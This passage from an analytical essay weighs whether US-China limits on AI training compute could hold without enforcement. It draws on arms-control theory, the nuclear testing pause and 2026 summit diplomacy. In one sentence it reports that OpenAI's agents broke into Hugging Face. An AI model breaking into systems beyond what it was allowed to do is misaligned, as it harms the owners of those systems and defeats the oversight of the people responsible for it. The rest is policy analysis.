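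Compute limits differ in depth, meaning how much they require states to change their behaviour. A cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, would have changed little for most developers at the time of the comparison. Both governments would probably have complied at first, but that would have been weak evidence that they would still comply once their companies wanted larger runs. MIRI's ceiling is a thousand times lower and would force both countries to abandon work in progress. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, compliance with the looser cap could not justify relying on goodwill under the tighter one.

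James Fearon identified another difficulty in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in the repeated game, but it also gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for a long time. A compute limit that froze the two countries where they stand would leave the United States with most of the chips and a lead of several months in models, and China would want compensation for accepting that indefinitely. Two governments that would both keep an agreement might spend years failing to reach one while their companies kept training larger models.

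### Inspections that reveal too much

Frightened governments in a stag hunt need reassurance, so each must have some way of seeing what the other is doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country under inspection. They found this difficulty in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors looking for weapons would also show his enemies where to bomb.

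Inspectors could learn a data centre's location and layout, which could help in planning a strike on it, and perhaps something about the military or intelligence work done on its machines. The threat of preventive strikes would make either government still more reluctant to let them in.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies with both military and civilian uses by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, looking closely exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Arms control has its worst prospects where both are true, and AI is close to that case, since a bank's chatbot and weapons-design software may run on the same kind of chip.

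Limits on FLOP avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors can count operations without judging what a model is for. They would still have to enter commercial data centres and tell training apart from ordinary use of existing models. Barnett finds some encouragement in START, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders would be unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI today, but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. Similarly, Finke argues that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted unprecedented international inspections because they greatly feared nuclear war.

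### Gray's paradox

As described earlier, Colin Gray argued that arms control is possible only between countries friendly enough not to need it. In terms of the repeated game, an agreement is unnecessary when neither side wants to exceed the limit, and impossible when the temptation to exceed it is too strong for any threat of retaliation to deter.

In theory, there is a middle ground between them. In the basic game, two governments with a d of 0.9 would race without an agreement and hold back with one, even though each would still like to cheat. Gray in effect claimed that real rivals are rarely in that position. He could point to the 1972 treaties, signed when both governments had already lost interest in nationwide missile defences. The best evidence against him may be the pause in nuclear testing, which has lasted three decades without a treaty in force.

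### The pause in nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried a pause before. They stopped nuclear testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty and no inspections. On 1 September 1961, after secret preparations, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it set off more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including the largest ever. The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later, but it did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. It had expected the pause to continue and had let its preparations lapse.

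The next attempt failed for the opposite reason. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The current pause in nuclear testing also began unilaterally. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China finished their last test series in 1996, shortly before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has never ratified it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

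The treaty has never taken effect, because all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and some have not. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified it by its thirtieth anniversary in September. Until it takes effect, no country can demand an on-site inspection or is legally required to share data from the treaty's monitoring stations. The stations work anyway and can detect tests of various sizes. By the anniversary, none of the five original nuclear powers had openly exploded a nuclear weapon since 1996.

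The United States and Russia stopped testing nuclear weapons without a court, sanction or threat of force to compel them. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and Russia about 700, and both learned to maintain their weapons with computer simulations and small experiments. They had little to gain from another explosion and some reason to fear what other countries would learn from testing. This looks like a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, one that requires little of states beyond what they would do anyway.

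China is harder to explain that way. It stopped after 45 tests and is now expanding its arsenal rapidly, so it would probably learn more from new explosions than the United States or Russia would. Its restraint makes sense if it expects both countries to follow any Chinese test with their own and gain data too. That would be reciprocity working in the middle ground Gray thought almost empty, though China may also be content with its existing designs or worried about its reputation.

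The pause has looked less secure since November 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position, though it promised not to test first. American officials accuse Russia and China of very small, secret test explosions, which both deny. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department tests warheads, not the department he instructed. Listeners disagreed about whether he meant explosions or missiles, and later statements by his vice president and defence secretary did not settle the matter.

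Putin replied that Russia would carry out a full test if the United States did, and Kommersant reports that he had the Novaya Zemlya test site prepared in case. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, warned of an uncontrollable spiral. Russia said in September 2026 that it was still keeping its moratorium, but called the treaty's prospects "hazy". Each government has made its restraint depend on the other's. That can sustain a pause for a long time, but a false accusation of cheating could end it.

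Compute limits would lack two advantages of the nuclear testing pause. Instruments around the world detect a sizeable explosion within minutes, but a prohibited training run produces no such signal. More importantly, a single test gives a country no lasting lead. The American government has estimated that it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test, and it has accepted that delay because falling two years behind in testing would not leave the country defenceless. A government that feared a rival's decisive AI breakthrough could not wait so long.

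### How far reputation and fear might go

Two researchers who have written about AI limits expect governments to comply for opposite reasons. Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations, since he assumes that the powers have no shared off-switch for each other's chips. Without an off-switch, even a small loss of sovereignty would be enough to make a country cheat, so he wants an agreement that gives each country plenty of room to withdraw or change the terms.

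The history of nuclear treaties gives only limited support for relying on reputation. The United States faced few consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty, and Russia's violation of the INF Treaty did not stop India and China from buying its oil. Reputation probably matters more to governments that want other agreements from the same partner, as Gorbachev's did.

Barnett instead relies on fear, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also enforce the limits on others. This fits the stag hunt unless a government fears the technology too much to race. That government would have to rely on sanctions or sabotage to enforce the limits.

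Fear can also fade. Barnett expects companies to lobby against limits as they grow richer, and he expects opposition from people who depend on AI for work or companionship. A long, successful pause would add to the opposition, since each year without a disaster would make the danger seem more remote. He classes the loss of public support as difficult to reverse. Finke assumes that governments would take the risk from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, because otherwise they would not negotiate limits. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. The American and Chinese governments have so far shown no comparable alarm about AI.

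### Do Washington and Beijing share the interest?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November, and AI came up each time. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Both sides also said they wanted "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and found that they meant different things by it, with the White House presenting a list of practical deals and Beijing presenting a doctrine.

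The September summit in Washington produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. China said in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should prevent its misuse.

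War on the Rocks (2026) classed these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements for reducing the risk of accidental conflict, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The new measures have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development.

Experts who spoke to VOA had similarly modest expectations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a warning. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be near the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States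 to believe it can catch up.

An incident channel is easy to keep because neither government gains by hiding a runaway agent that might start a war. The governments have almost none of the temptation to cheat that makes compute limits difficult. The channel is still useful preparation for those limits, because a government that suspected a hidden training run would need some way to ask about it.

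On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next round of US-China talks would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and Beijing objected.

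Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on Chinese state media. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no AI system should launch a major operation by itself. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement Bessent described resembles the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

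In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He is right about that understanding, because it requires neither side to give up anything it wants. But a government that regards its lead as its main protection would find a compute limit hard to accept and even harder to keep.

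Trump's remarks are consistent with this. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching, and he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A leader with these views would probably put the chance of losing control far below the 14 percent at which the prize stops being attractive in the earlier example.

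Beijing has not offered to slow down either. In its latest five-year plan, the Chinese government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI at the centre, and Chinese officials treat American chip controls as an attempt to hold the country back. They would probably see an American proposal for a pause as another such attempt, particularly while the United States has more chips. Xi's references to human control may reflect real concern, since War on the Rocks notes that China worries about AI as a threat to the Communist Party as well as to international security. That concern could eventually give him his own reason to support a limit.

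Some of the loudest calls for restraint have come from people who build the technology. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of development and seek global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, one of the three men who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

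These warnings could change what leaders believe, and a self-enforcing limit depends more on those beliefs than on any detail of its text. The warnings are weaker evidence of what companies would accept. None of these developers has promised to stop while competitors continue, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to gain from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking of the leading developers.

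Personal relations between the leaders are a poor substitute for shared beliefs. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and a limit that depended on him would last no longer than that.

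The same leaders have committed to little on nuclear weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable or any plan for arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they are expected to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce.
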